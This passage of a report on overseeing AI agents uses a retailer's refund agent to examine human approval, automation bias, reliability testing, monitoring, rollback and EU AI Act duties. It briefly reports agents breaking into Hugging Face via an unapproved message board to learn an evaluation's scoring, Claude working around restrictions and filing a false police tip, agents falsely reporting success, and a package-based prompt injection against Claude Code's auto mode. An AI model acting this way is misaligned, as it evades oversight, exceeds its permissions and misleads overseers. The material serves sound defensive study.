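A yes-or-no answer suits simple actions, such as opening a database. For more complex work, IMDA suggests letting the person edit the plan before the agent starts. For high-risk actions, the deployer can also require a written reason for the decision. The retailer might ask for a one-line reason for every refusal, which would help staff explain the decision to the customer later. These reasons are no longer useful if a clerk enters "agrees with policy" 100 times in a row.

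#### When nobody answers

An agent shouldn't treat a lack of response as approval. IMDA recommends denying an action by default if the human supervisors are unreachable or if the agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers.

If nobody answers the refund agent's request for approval, denying the action should mean holding the payment, not refusing the customer's claim. The system could pass the request to a second clerk after two hours and to a manager after a day. Meanwhile, it would send the customer a standard email saying that a person will decide and by when. The retailer has to consider its legal deadlines for refunds when it sets these times.

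An agent can safely wait for approval only if it hasn't left something half done. Suppose it can cancel an order and then create a replacement. If it stops for approval between the two steps and nobody answers over a weekend, the customer is left without an order, so the checkpoint should come before the cancellation.

### Whether people catch the errors

Psychologists found automation bias in settings such as aviation long before AI agents existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. The report adds that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

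Approving and refusing should therefore take about the same effort on the retailer's approval screen. If approving takes one click and refusing requires a form with six boxes, clerks save time whenever they ignore an error.

An AI system's errors can mislead even experts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites 2020 research in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

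#### A test with 1,053 people

The most relevant experiment on approving agents' actions comes from Anthropic's article on auto mode. Auto mode is a Claude Code feature that automatically reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous, so users don't have to approve every step. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was as safe as human approval.

A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the study changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

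The share of dangerous commands that the testers refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. A clerk who reviews all 50 of the retailer's large refunds in one sitting could likewise catch fewer bad ones toward the end, so it would make sense to divide the refunds among several people or spread them over the day.

Anthropic's figures also show that the testers would have added little to the automated check. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. The two together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

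There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to the retailer's clerks. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was arguing for a change to it. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A clerk with three minutes, a photograph and responsibility for the budget may well do better. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands auto mode blocked, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%.

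Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He also doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing the code.

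#### How users behave in practice

Anthropic's usage data suggest that people pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of those rejections probably reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan, and most individual actions are harmless. Still, the difference is a reason to ask clerks about a whole case ("Should we refund this customer, and how much?") instead of several small steps.

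Anthropic's earlier research on autonomy found that people change how they supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

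That interpretation is plausible, but an interruption doesn't prove that the user caught an error. Anthropic classified the reasons for a large sample of interruptions. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The users are also mostly software developers who see the results of their own projects. A clerk supervising 1,000 strangers' complaints is much less likely to notice when something goes wrong.

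Anthropic also found that people were less involved in harder work. They had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Some review may also happen in customers' own systems, where Anthropic can't see it.

### Measuring the reviewers

IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, which it calls the human override rate, and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean reviewers are approving everything. Very short response times may mean they are tired or trust the agent too much. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ a lot from everyone else's.

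None of these signs is conclusive. An agent that makes few mistakes gives reviewers few reasons to override it. The override rate, *r*, depends on three other numbers:

*r* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Suppose *f* is zero and the clerk overrides one of the 50 large refunds each day, so the override rate *r* is 2%. That rate is consistent with an agent that is wrong 2% of the time and a clerk who catches every error. It is also consistent with an agent that is wrong 20% of the time and a clerk who catches a tenth of the errors, letting nine bad refunds through every day.

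The retailer can find out which is happening by planting errors, as Anthropic did in its experiment. It could add two false cases to the clerk's queue each day, such as a photograph of the wrong product, and connect them to a dummy payment tool. After 20 working days, it would have 40 results. If the clerk had caught ten, *d* would be about 25%. An override rate of 2% on the real cases would then mean the agent was wrong about 8% of the time. The extra reviews would take six minutes a day. The estimate is only fair if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, so the best source is mistakes the agent has already made.

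Response times also need careful interpretation. A clerk who approves a £400 refund in eight seconds can't have read the complaint and looked at the photograph. But 40 seconds might be enough for an experienced clerk when the fault is obvious, and a two-hour response may only mean the clerk was at lunch. Organisations can learn more by recording whether the clerk opened the photograph and by comparing the same clerk's speed at the start and end of a shift.

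The retailer's incentives matter as much as its measurements. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for the financial system, recommended in a June 2026 draft that performance measures reward the quality of oversight decisions. If the retailer pays a bonus for clearing the queue quickly, its clerks have a strong incentive to approve. The draft also treats frequent overrides as worth investigating, because they may mean the agent is badly suited to the work.

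Even a conscientious reviewer may get worse over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies an older idea, the irony of automation, to agents. As a system becomes more capable, people get less practice at the work and find it harder to step in on the rare occasions when it fails. At the retailer, a clerk who hasn't settled a complaint in a year may no longer know what ordinary shipping damage looks like. The retailer could have each clerk handle 20 complaints a week without the agent. At six minutes each, this would use up two hours of the time the agent saves per clerk each week, but someone could then take over when the stop button has to be pressed.

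### Reviewing a shortlist

In recruitment, a human checkpoint can seem well placed and still miss the people an agent harms. X0PA, a recruitment software company, describes its approach in IMDA's framework. Its agents work through several stages of hiring, but human recruiters and managers decide on the shortlist and the final selection. They see each candidate's matching score and the reasons for the ranking, and can override it.

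X0PA also trains users on specific ways its agents fail. The agents may misread unusual career paths, and their assessments may be less reliable for candidates with little structured data. Interview agents may miss things such as communication style or the particular demands of a field. This training is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because a recruiter who sees a career break on a CV knows to check the agent's assessment.

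X0PA gives no figures on how often recruiters override the agents, so its account doesn't show whether the checkpoints work. A score may also influence recruiters before they read an application. The retailer could reduce this by having recruiters assess a few candidates before seeing their scores, though that would take longer.

A bigger problem is that recruiters tend to look at the top of the list. If the retailer's agent shortlists ten of 200 applicants, a recruiter who checks those ten carefully could reject someone it ranked too high, but would never see the good candidate it ranked 150th. The recruiter should also read a random sample of the other 190. Reading twenty applications at five minutes each would take an hour and 40 minutes.

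X0PA uses recruiters' feedback to refine the system. This can correct the agent's errors, but it can also teach the agent the recruiters' prejudices, so somebody should check the overrides before the agent learns from them.

### The dispute over human approval

Regulators and researchers disagree about how much protection human approval can provide. The FSB has mostly supported human approval. In final guidance published on 15 October 2026, it asked financial firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The guidance is voluntary. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the guidance describes a large life insurer whose tests showed that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised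 systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

The FSB also dropped its June draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and instead warned that agents don't reason like humans. The change is sensible. A manager who has watched an employee handle small refunds well can reasonably guess how they would handle large ones, but that guess is much less safe with an agent.

The retailer's £50 limit is a risk-based trigger. It takes eleven and a half hours of staff time a day, including refusals and audits, and it makes customers with the largest claims wait longest. It also depends on someone predicting where the risk will be, and nobody predicted the problem with Ms Reid's two lamps.

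Officials had sounded more doubtful in May, when Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB itself thought it more important to retain overall accountability. A firm can do both by making a senior manager responsible for the agent and still requiring approval for large payments. Which comes first matters when reviewers catch very little, because a firm that prioritizes accountability could then drop the approvals and spend the money on tighter limits, with the manager still responsible for the results.

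Accountability often takes effect after the harm. A customer whose claim the agent wrongly refuses gains nothing from a director's responsibility unless the customer complains and someone corrects the decision. Accountability alone wouldn't satisfy Article 14, which requires that people be able to intervene.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 can work for agents. It depends on people being able to understand the agent's behaviour in real time and to halt or reverse its actions. Agents may work faster than anyone can follow, especially when several interact. An automatic stop button works only if someone has specified the dangerous event in advance, and the system can't return to a safe state if the agent has done something irreversible. The provider may also know too little about the underlying model to help overseers interpret it.

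This criticism is strong for a group of agents trading with each other, but weaker for the refund agent, which spends most of a complaint waiting for the customer to reply. The one-hour delay on large payments would also give someone time to stop them. Gardhouse and colleagues also focus on whether an agent can be controlled, while the experiments on automation bias suggest that the human reviewer may be just as weak a safeguard. They propose changing the law, which would take years, and deployers of high-risk agents would keep their current duties in the meantime. They acknowledge that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using an agent.

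Another approach is to give an agent more autonomy as its record improves. The refund agent could start with a limit of £10, and the retailer could raise it to £50 after a month in which audits found very few errors. The FSB's draft includes a version of this, in which firms limit what agents can reach until they are confident in them and use performance to decide when to change the form of oversight. The retailer gives up some of the savings in the early months and has to keep auditing afterwards. It also has to lower the limit when the vendor updates the model, because the good record came from the old version. A clean record on £10 refunds is also weak evidence of how the agent will handle £400 ones, which attract more determined fraud.

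AI can also help with the review. In what the FSB's draft calls "AI-in-the-loop", automated alerts direct people to the cases that need their attention. Auto mode goes further and makes most of the decisions. An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and Anthropic found that auto mode's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. But when Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, the check missed 12% of them, and still missed 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. If the reviewer and the agent run on the same model, they may also misread the same photograph. Someone still has to test the reviewer, and the clerks get even less practice.

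The retailer should probably have an automated check review all the refund agent's actions and keep the clerks for refusals and large refunds, where a customer's story needs judgement. It should then plant errors to see how many the clerks catch. The FSB's draft suggests dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value, but a second approver won't help much if each clerk catches only 13.6% of errors. Two clerks working independently would together catch about 25%, and they would probably catch fewer because each would expect the other to have looked. In that case, the retailer would do better to lower the amount that the agent can pay.

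## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Since clerks catch only some of the agent's mistakes, the retailer needs an agent that makes few of them. Testing before release can find the common mistakes, but many of the rare ones will show up only once the agent is working with real customers.

### Accuracy without a single right answer

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state accuracy levels and how they measured them in the instructions for use.

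Gardhouse and colleagues argue that terms such as accuracy and consistency suit a classifier much better than an agent. A bank can run a credit model on 10,000 old loans, compare its predictions with what borrowers did, and report the share it got right. It can repeat the test a year later to check consistency. But many agents' tasks have no agreed correct answer to test against. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no allocation is clearly correct. Measuring consistency doesn't solve this, because in practice it usually means measuring how much accuracy or robustness varies over time.

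Robustness fits agents better because it concerns how stable their behaviour is when conditions change. However, Article 15 treats it mainly as resilience to technical faults and suggests remedies such as backup systems. An agent can pursue its goal badly without any technical fault.

In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's vending-machine experiment, Claude might have scored well on a test that graded each action separately, since it handled much of the ordering competently. But the machine had lost money by the end of the month. Claude also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and tried to contact Anthropic's security team when someone told it that it was a computer program. Few people would have thought to include such behavior in an accuracy test.

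For the second phase, Anthropic used better models and oversight tools, and added a second agent as "CEO". Results in its own offices improved substantially. The losses at the *Wall Street Journal* came from this improved system, so its results at Anthropic were a poor guide to how it would do at the newspaper. Gardhouse and colleagues say the researchers could not have anticipated the creative ways customers found to derail Claude.

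The refund agent's work is easier to score where there is a correct order, amount and deadline. Other decisions have several acceptable answers. If a customer misses the deadline by two days because of a hospital stay, the agent could reasonably propose a refund or pass the case to a clerk, but it must not refuse the refund on its own. The retailer can test such cases by listing acceptable and unacceptable outcomes instead of one right answer.

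Article 15 doesn't apply to the refund agent, because the agent isn't high-risk. The article will apply to the recruitment agent, for which accuracy is much harder to define. The vendor could report how often the agent agrees with past recruiters, but that would count the recruiters' prejudices as correct answers.

### Small errors over many steps

The refund agent takes about 12 actions per complaint. If each action succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that a complaint finishes without an error is 0.99¹², or 88.6%. About 114 of the day's 1,000 complaints would then contain at least one error. If each action succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 12 complaints would. Errors become more likely as the number of actions grows, so a complaint that takes 40 actions at 99% has only a 67% chance of finishing without one.

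Failures are rarely independent, though. An error rate of 1% means 120 errors in 12,000 actions. Those errors could affect 120 complaints if each occurred in a different complaint, or only ten if they occurred at every step of those ten. The estimate of 114 is therefore close to the worst case for the number of customers affected.

Errors tend to cluster because a confusing email makes several steps harder, and because one wrong fact leads to errors in the steps that depend on it. Once the agent had noted the wrong order number for Ms Reid's lamp, it checked the wrong returns period and paid the wrong amount. Errors can also cluster over time. A bad update from the vendor could cause the same error in hundreds of complaints on one day, which a yearly average would hide. But agents sometimes notice a mistake and recover, so an error in one step doesn't always lead to a bad result.

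The number of faulty cases is also a poor measure of the harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. An unnecessary order lookup and a refund to a stranger would each count as one error, so the retailer should set separate limits for them.

### Why one success isn't enough

An agent that passes a task 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of passing it eight times in a row (0.9⁸). This matters to the retailer because it receives the same kinds of complaint every day. A demonstration in which the agent handles each kind once is very weak evidence of how it will perform over a month.

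Repeated trials also show whether an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. One agent might always fail on the same tenth of tasks, while another fails a tenth of the time on every task. Both score 90%. The retailer could make the first agent safe by sending those tasks to staff, but this would not work for the second, which could fail on any task.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites customer-service tests from 2024 in which OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 61% of retail tasks on one attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have handled some tasks reliably and others badly.

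A larger study suggests that newer models still have this problem. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Each model attempted every task 20 times. A program then checked the company's simulated records and failed any attempt with a wrong, missing or extra change.

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks passed at all 20 attempts |
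|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

The gap between Opus 5 and Qwen is much wider in the second column. Tasks that Opus 5 passed every time account for about 71% of its successes, compared with 21% for Qwen. Yet Qwen passed 89% of the tasks at least once, so a vendor that showed only its best run could give an impressive demonstration.

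These figures don't predict the refund agent's error rate. Retail was the easiest of the five areas, and Opus 5 averaged 81% there. The simulated customers were also cooperative and never changed what they wanted, unlike many real ones. Newer models have come out since, though the one *CoworkerBench* tested was still inconsistent.

The most worrying finding for a deployer is that many failed attempts ended normally after valid actions. Li and colleagues describe agents that updated the wrong record and reported success, and others that carried on after a failed lookup or tool error as if the step had succeeded. The retailer can't rely on error messages or polite closing emails to find such failures, so it has to compare the agent's emails with the records in its order and payment systems.

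*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general-assistant and customer-service tasks, with five runs of each task. Overall reliability improved only slightly over those 24 months, though it improved more on customer-service tasks. The newest models also broke rules much less often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in customer service.

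The study found that most models coped well with simulated technical faults, such as a service timing out, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. This finding fits poorly with Article 15's emphasis on technical faults. Li and colleagues found many more failures involving tools, perhaps because their category was broader. An agent can handle a timeout by retrying, but if the system rejects a refund because the order number is wrong, the agent has to work out what to do differently.

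A benchmark can also be wrong. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in its customer-service test because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The retailer should have an experienced clerk check its test cases, or it may change agent behavior that was already right.

### A test plan for the refund agent

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes the task, follows policy, uses its tools correctly and handles errors. The retailer should also test the agent by trying to make it break its limits.

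| What to test | Example | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | A customer with two lamps says that one is broken | The agent finds out which lamp, refunds the right amount and changes nothing else |
| Policy | A valid claim for £60 | The agent asks for approval in every run |
| Tool use | The payment system returns an error | The agent doesn't tell the customer that the refund has gone through |
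| Robustness | The same complaint with spelling mistakes, or in French | The decision stays the same |
| Forbidden actions | A customer asks for the refund on someone else's card | The agent declines, and the payment system would block it anyway |
| Several agents | The agent that reads emails passes on the wrong order number | The paying agent or ordinary code notices and stops |

For forbidden actions, the retailer should record separately whether the agent tried and whether the system stopped it. If the agent tries to pay a different card in 30 of 100 runs and the system blocks every attempt, the retailer loses no money, but the result shows that one wrong setting in the payment system would be expensive. The tests should also cover prompt injection and access to other customers' data.

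City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test access to its data. According to IMDA, Knovel logged in to accounts with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about data those accounts were not allowed to see. For instance, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. This method can expose leaks that a single direct question would miss.

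As in an audit, the retailer should check the agent's steps too. In tests by Google and several Singapore government agencies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details the application didn't need. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on all the information it had.

If the vendor wants to rely on the agent's own confidence scores, the retailer should test those too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* asked models to rate their confidence after each task. On customer service tasks, most models' scores were no better than chance at separating successes from failures.

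Ordinary code can check amounts, order numbers and approvals, but a person or another model has to judge whether an email is misleading. If a model does this, a person should check a sample of its judgements.

The number of runs depends on how rare a fault the retailer needs to rule out. To be 95% confident that the agent pays the wrong person in fewer than one in 1,000 complaints, the retailer needs about 3,000 runs with no such payment. This holds only if the test cases resemble real complaints. A fault that affects one complaint in 10,000 would probably escape this test, but would occur about every ten days after release.

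### Testing agents together

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that "a system of safe agents is not necessarily a safe system of agents". In one of its invented examples, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. A second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third reorganises the factory and a fourth books trucks and warehouses. The last three agents do their jobs correctly, so testing them separately would find nothing wrong.

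Agents can also misunderstand each other when neither has made a mistake. In another example, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning no longer in immediate danger. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean that the substation is fixed and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand then causes a second blackout.

The refund agent could have the same problem if the retailer splits it into a part that reads emails and a part that pays. Suppose the reading part enters "none" under "fault" whenever a customer forgets to describe one. The paying part might treat this as a statement from the customer that the lamp works. Separate values for "not stated" and "no fault" would prevent the confusion, but the retailer may find out that it needs them only by running both parts together.

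Adding a second agent to check the first helps less than it seems to. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that agents built on the same or similar models can fail together on the same inputs. A checker that caught 90% of errors would reduce the 114 faulty complaints a day to about 11, but one built on a similar model may catch fewer. The retailer can measure the share it catches by testing it on errors the first agent has actually made.

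### When the test itself causes harm

Realistic tests are more informative, but an agent with access to real systems can do damage during a test. Two incidents in 2026 involved leading AI companies.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research. According to the investigation, the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated there, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

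The incident shows that the test environment itself needs testing. Before an evaluation, someone should try to reach the internet and other agents from inside it. Monitoring also has to cover agents as a group, because coordination may not be visible in any one agent's record. OpenAI promised in its technical report to improve supervision, infrastructure and incident response, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). The blog criticised the report for containing little self-reflection about OpenAI's decisions and safety culture.

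In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In July, Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Companies may monitor tests less closely than live products because they assume tests can't affect outsiders, but this case shows that they can.

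The retailer should test the agent with invented customers, a dummy payment tool and a mail system that can't send anything outside the company. The tests should also include tasks that the agent can't complete within its limits, to see whether it stops or looks for a way around them.

Slow detection would also leave the retailer with more cases to put right. A fault affecting 1% of complaints harms about ten customers a day, so the retailer would have about ten cases if it noticed within a day and about 600 if it took two months.

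### Releasing the agent gradually

IMDA suggests limiting the first release by who uses the agent, which tools it has or which systems it can reach. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, limited all three when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. Initially, only its own employees could use the agents, and only on lower-risk systems. The agents also couldn't connect to outside tools at first. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and a controlled way to connect approved tools. It is now extending access to developers in other agencies, with vendors and contractors to follow.

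The retailer can't train its customers, but it can choose which complaints the agent receives. It could start by giving the agent copies of real complaints without letting it send or pay anything, then compare the agent's proposals with what clerks did. The privacy assessment has to cover this stage because the complaints contain personal data. Next, the agent could handle 50 simple complaints a day, each involving a single cheap order.

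After 30 days, the agent would have handled 1,500 complaints. A fault that affects one in 1,000 would have about a 78% chance of appearing at least once. For a fault that affects one in 10,000, the chance would be 14%, so a clean first month doesn't justify removing the spending limits.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests requiring minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot. The retailer should write these down before the pilot starts, when nobody is under pressure to meet a launch date. For example, it might allow a few payments of slightly the wrong amount but none to the wrong person.

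### Alerts

The simplest alerts respond to a single event, such as an attempt to use a forbidden tool, but a series of permitted actions can also do harm. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give the example of five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. Each looks normal, but together they suggest that someone is splitting up a payment to stay below a reporting threshold. They also argue that an agent can become unsafe without any change to its code or permissions, because its inputs change and attackers learn its limits. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments, but fraud teams already look for patterns like the split payment.

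The refund agent's alerts might look like this.

| Signal | When to alert | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to pay a different card | Once | The system disables the payment tool and calls the person on duty |
| The same tool call repeated | Ten times in one complaint | The system stops the task and gives the complaint to a clerk |
| Refunds just under £50 to one address | Three in a week | The system holds the next refund, and a clerk reviews them all |
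| Confirmation email without a matching payment | Once | A clerk corrects the case and looks for others |
| Proposed refusals | More than 130 in a day | A clerk reviews a sample that day |

The last threshold is based on an assumed normal rate of 100 proposed refusals per 1,000 complaints. If complaints were independent, the standard deviation would be about 9.5, so 130 refusals would be roughly three standard deviations above normal. An alert is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the agent is at fault, since a sale or a new returns policy could also increase refusals.

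Too many alerts would recreate the problem of clerks clicking "yes" all day. IMDA recommends matching the response to the risk, so that a minor alert waits for a scheduled review and a serious one pauses the agent. The retailer should count how many alerts reveal a real problem and adjust the thresholds whose alerts rarely do.

Marín and Chaudhary also propose that automatic controls should only tighten an agent's limits. The retailer could let its monitoring system cut the refund limit from £50 to £10 at night, but only a manager could raise it again. An attacker who fooled the monitoring system then couldn't use it to raise the limit.

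### Stopping the agent and going back

The retailer needs ways to restrict the agent without shutting it down completely. If the agent is misreading photographs, the system can send complaints with photographs to staff and let the agent handle the rest. If the agent is paying strangers, the retailer has to disable the payment tool at once. Staff should practise both responses on invented complaints, partly to check that the person on duty has the right password.

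Stopping the agent also creates a queue of complaints. At six minutes each, 1,000 complaints a day take 100 hours of work, and the retailer may no longer employ enough clerks to do it. It should decide in advance which cases staff will handle first and what it will tell the other customers.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. The retailer or its vendor has to keep the old instructions, tool settings and model version together, since the old instructions may produce different behavior with a new model. The contract should specify how long the old model will remain available. If the faulty version saved notes wrongly describing customers as dishonest, the restored version will read them, so the retailer also has to remove everything the agent stored in memory after the fault began. Rollback does not recover money or emails that the agent has already sent.

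### Retesting after a change

Changing an agent's model, prompt or tools can invalidate earlier test results. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events trigger a review, including technical changes, a new business context, worsening performance and new legal requirements. If the retailer starts selling fridges, for example, the agent will handle larger claims and perhaps face different consumer rules, even if its software hasn't changed.

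IMDA would allow a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and reserve a full one for a new model or more autonomy. This is sensible for meetings and paperwork, but less so for testing. Because some models are sensitive to rewording, even a small edit to the prompt should trigger the standard tests, which take little effort to rerun once they exist.

The retailer should run the same tests several times on both the old and new versions. A fall from 95 successes to 90 in 100 runs could easily be chance, so the retailer may need several hundred runs to be sure. It should also check which cases changed, because an update could fix ten harmless wording problems, introduce one payment to a stranger, and still raise the overall score.

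A vendor may also change something without telling anyone. The contract can require notice, but the retailer can check for itself by running the same 50 complaints through the agent every night in the test environment. If the agent handles several of them differently, someone should find out why before the morning's emails arrive.

### Monitoring and serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this a better fit for agents than Article 15, because agents often fail only after release. However, Article 9 covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. That may leave out harm from interactions the provider didn't foresee.

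Article 72 requires providers to monitor systems after sale and to have a plan for collecting and analysing performance data, including data from deployers. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed could pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Gardhouse and colleagues find it concerning that the Act requires so little else of deployers on performance, given that deployers choose an agent's tools and permissions.

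A serious incident, under the Act, is one that leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. Article 73 requires the provider to report the incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but the limit is ten days if someone has died, and two for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in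 a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Anyone planning a rollback should therefore save a complete copy of the faulty version first.

These duties will apply to the recruitment agent from December 2027. If the agent unlawfully ranked women below equally qualified men, that could be a serious incident. No applicant could detect the bias from their own rejection, so the retailer would find it only by comparing results across many applicants.

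No such duties apply to the refund agent, but the GDPR still does. If the agent emails one customer's details to another, the retailer must normally notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The AI Act's deadline also runs from when the company becomes aware of the problem, so a company that took two months to notice an incident like the false police tip could still report it on time.

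## Assigning responsibility for what the agent does

When the agent goes wrong, several companies and people may have contributed. The retailer needs to know beforehand which of them will fix the problem, which will have to explain it, and which will have to pay.

Someone is responsible for a task if it is their job to do it. They are answerable for it if they have to explain what happened and fix any problems. They are liable if the law can make them pay compensation or a penalty. For the refund agent, these could be three different parties. An engineer at the vendor may be responsible for installing a model update, the retailer's head of customer service may be answerable for how the agent treats customers, and the retailer may be liable to a customer who is refunded too little. Regulators use the words more loosely. When they say a firm remains responsible, they mostly mean that it is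 answerable and may be liable, even if another company did the work.

An AI agent can do tasks, but it can't be held responsible for them or pay compensation. *AI agent agency* considers whether agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, could determine who is responsible. That law relies on human agents having interests and a reputation of their own to protect. An AI agent has neither, and it follows rules set by several parties at once, from the model's trainers to its users.

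### Who knows what and who controls what

IMDA lists six kinds of party in the value chain, the organisations that supply and use an agent. What each party knows and controls varies by product. For the refund agent, it is roughly as follows.

| Party | In the retailer's case | What it knows best | What it can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that owns the model | The model's training and test results | The model's behaviour and the timing of updates |
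| Platform provider | The cloud service on which the vendor builds agents | Outages, and which version ran when | Hosting, and the logging and identity features on offer |
| System provider | The vendor | The instructions and how the parts fit together | The agent's design and choice of model |
| Tool provider | The payment company and the courier | Errors and odd requests at its own tool | What the tool will accept |
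| Deployer | The retailer | Its customers, products and policies | Permissions, spending limits and whether to use the agent at all |
| End user | Customers, and clerks who approve refunds | The facts of the complaint | What they tell the agent or approve |

One organisation can have several of these roles. If the retailer built its own agent, it would be both system provider and deployer, and it alone would be responsible for the instructions.

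A report quoted in *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks*, an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, suggests how the layers could work together. Model providers would build basic tools for monitoring, logging and emergency shutdown. System providers would adapt these to the risks of a particular use, and deployers would add oversight and reporting. This is sensible, but each layer depends on the one before, so the retailer can't use a shutdown feature that the vendor never connected.

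### The many hands problem

Each party can do its job properly and still leave customers unprotected. Suppose the model developer tests an update on general benchmarks and publishes accurate release notes. The vendor checks that the agent still handles its standard complaints, all of which involve a single item. The retailer's clerks carefully review every refund above its £50 limit. Customers who bought two lamps then start getting refunds for the wrong one. No party has broken a rule, because none was responsible for testing the new model on complaints about two similar orders.

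Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem", a term that Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in 1996. Knowledge, control and responsibility are split among participants, none of whom sees the whole risk. They argue that the AI Act reflects this split by giving each role its own duties, but relies on companies further down the chain being able to manage risks using what the companies above choose to disclose. Tool providers are the hardest case because their tools determine much of what an agent can do, yet they are usually neither model providors nor system providers under the Act, which relies mainly on contracts to involve them.

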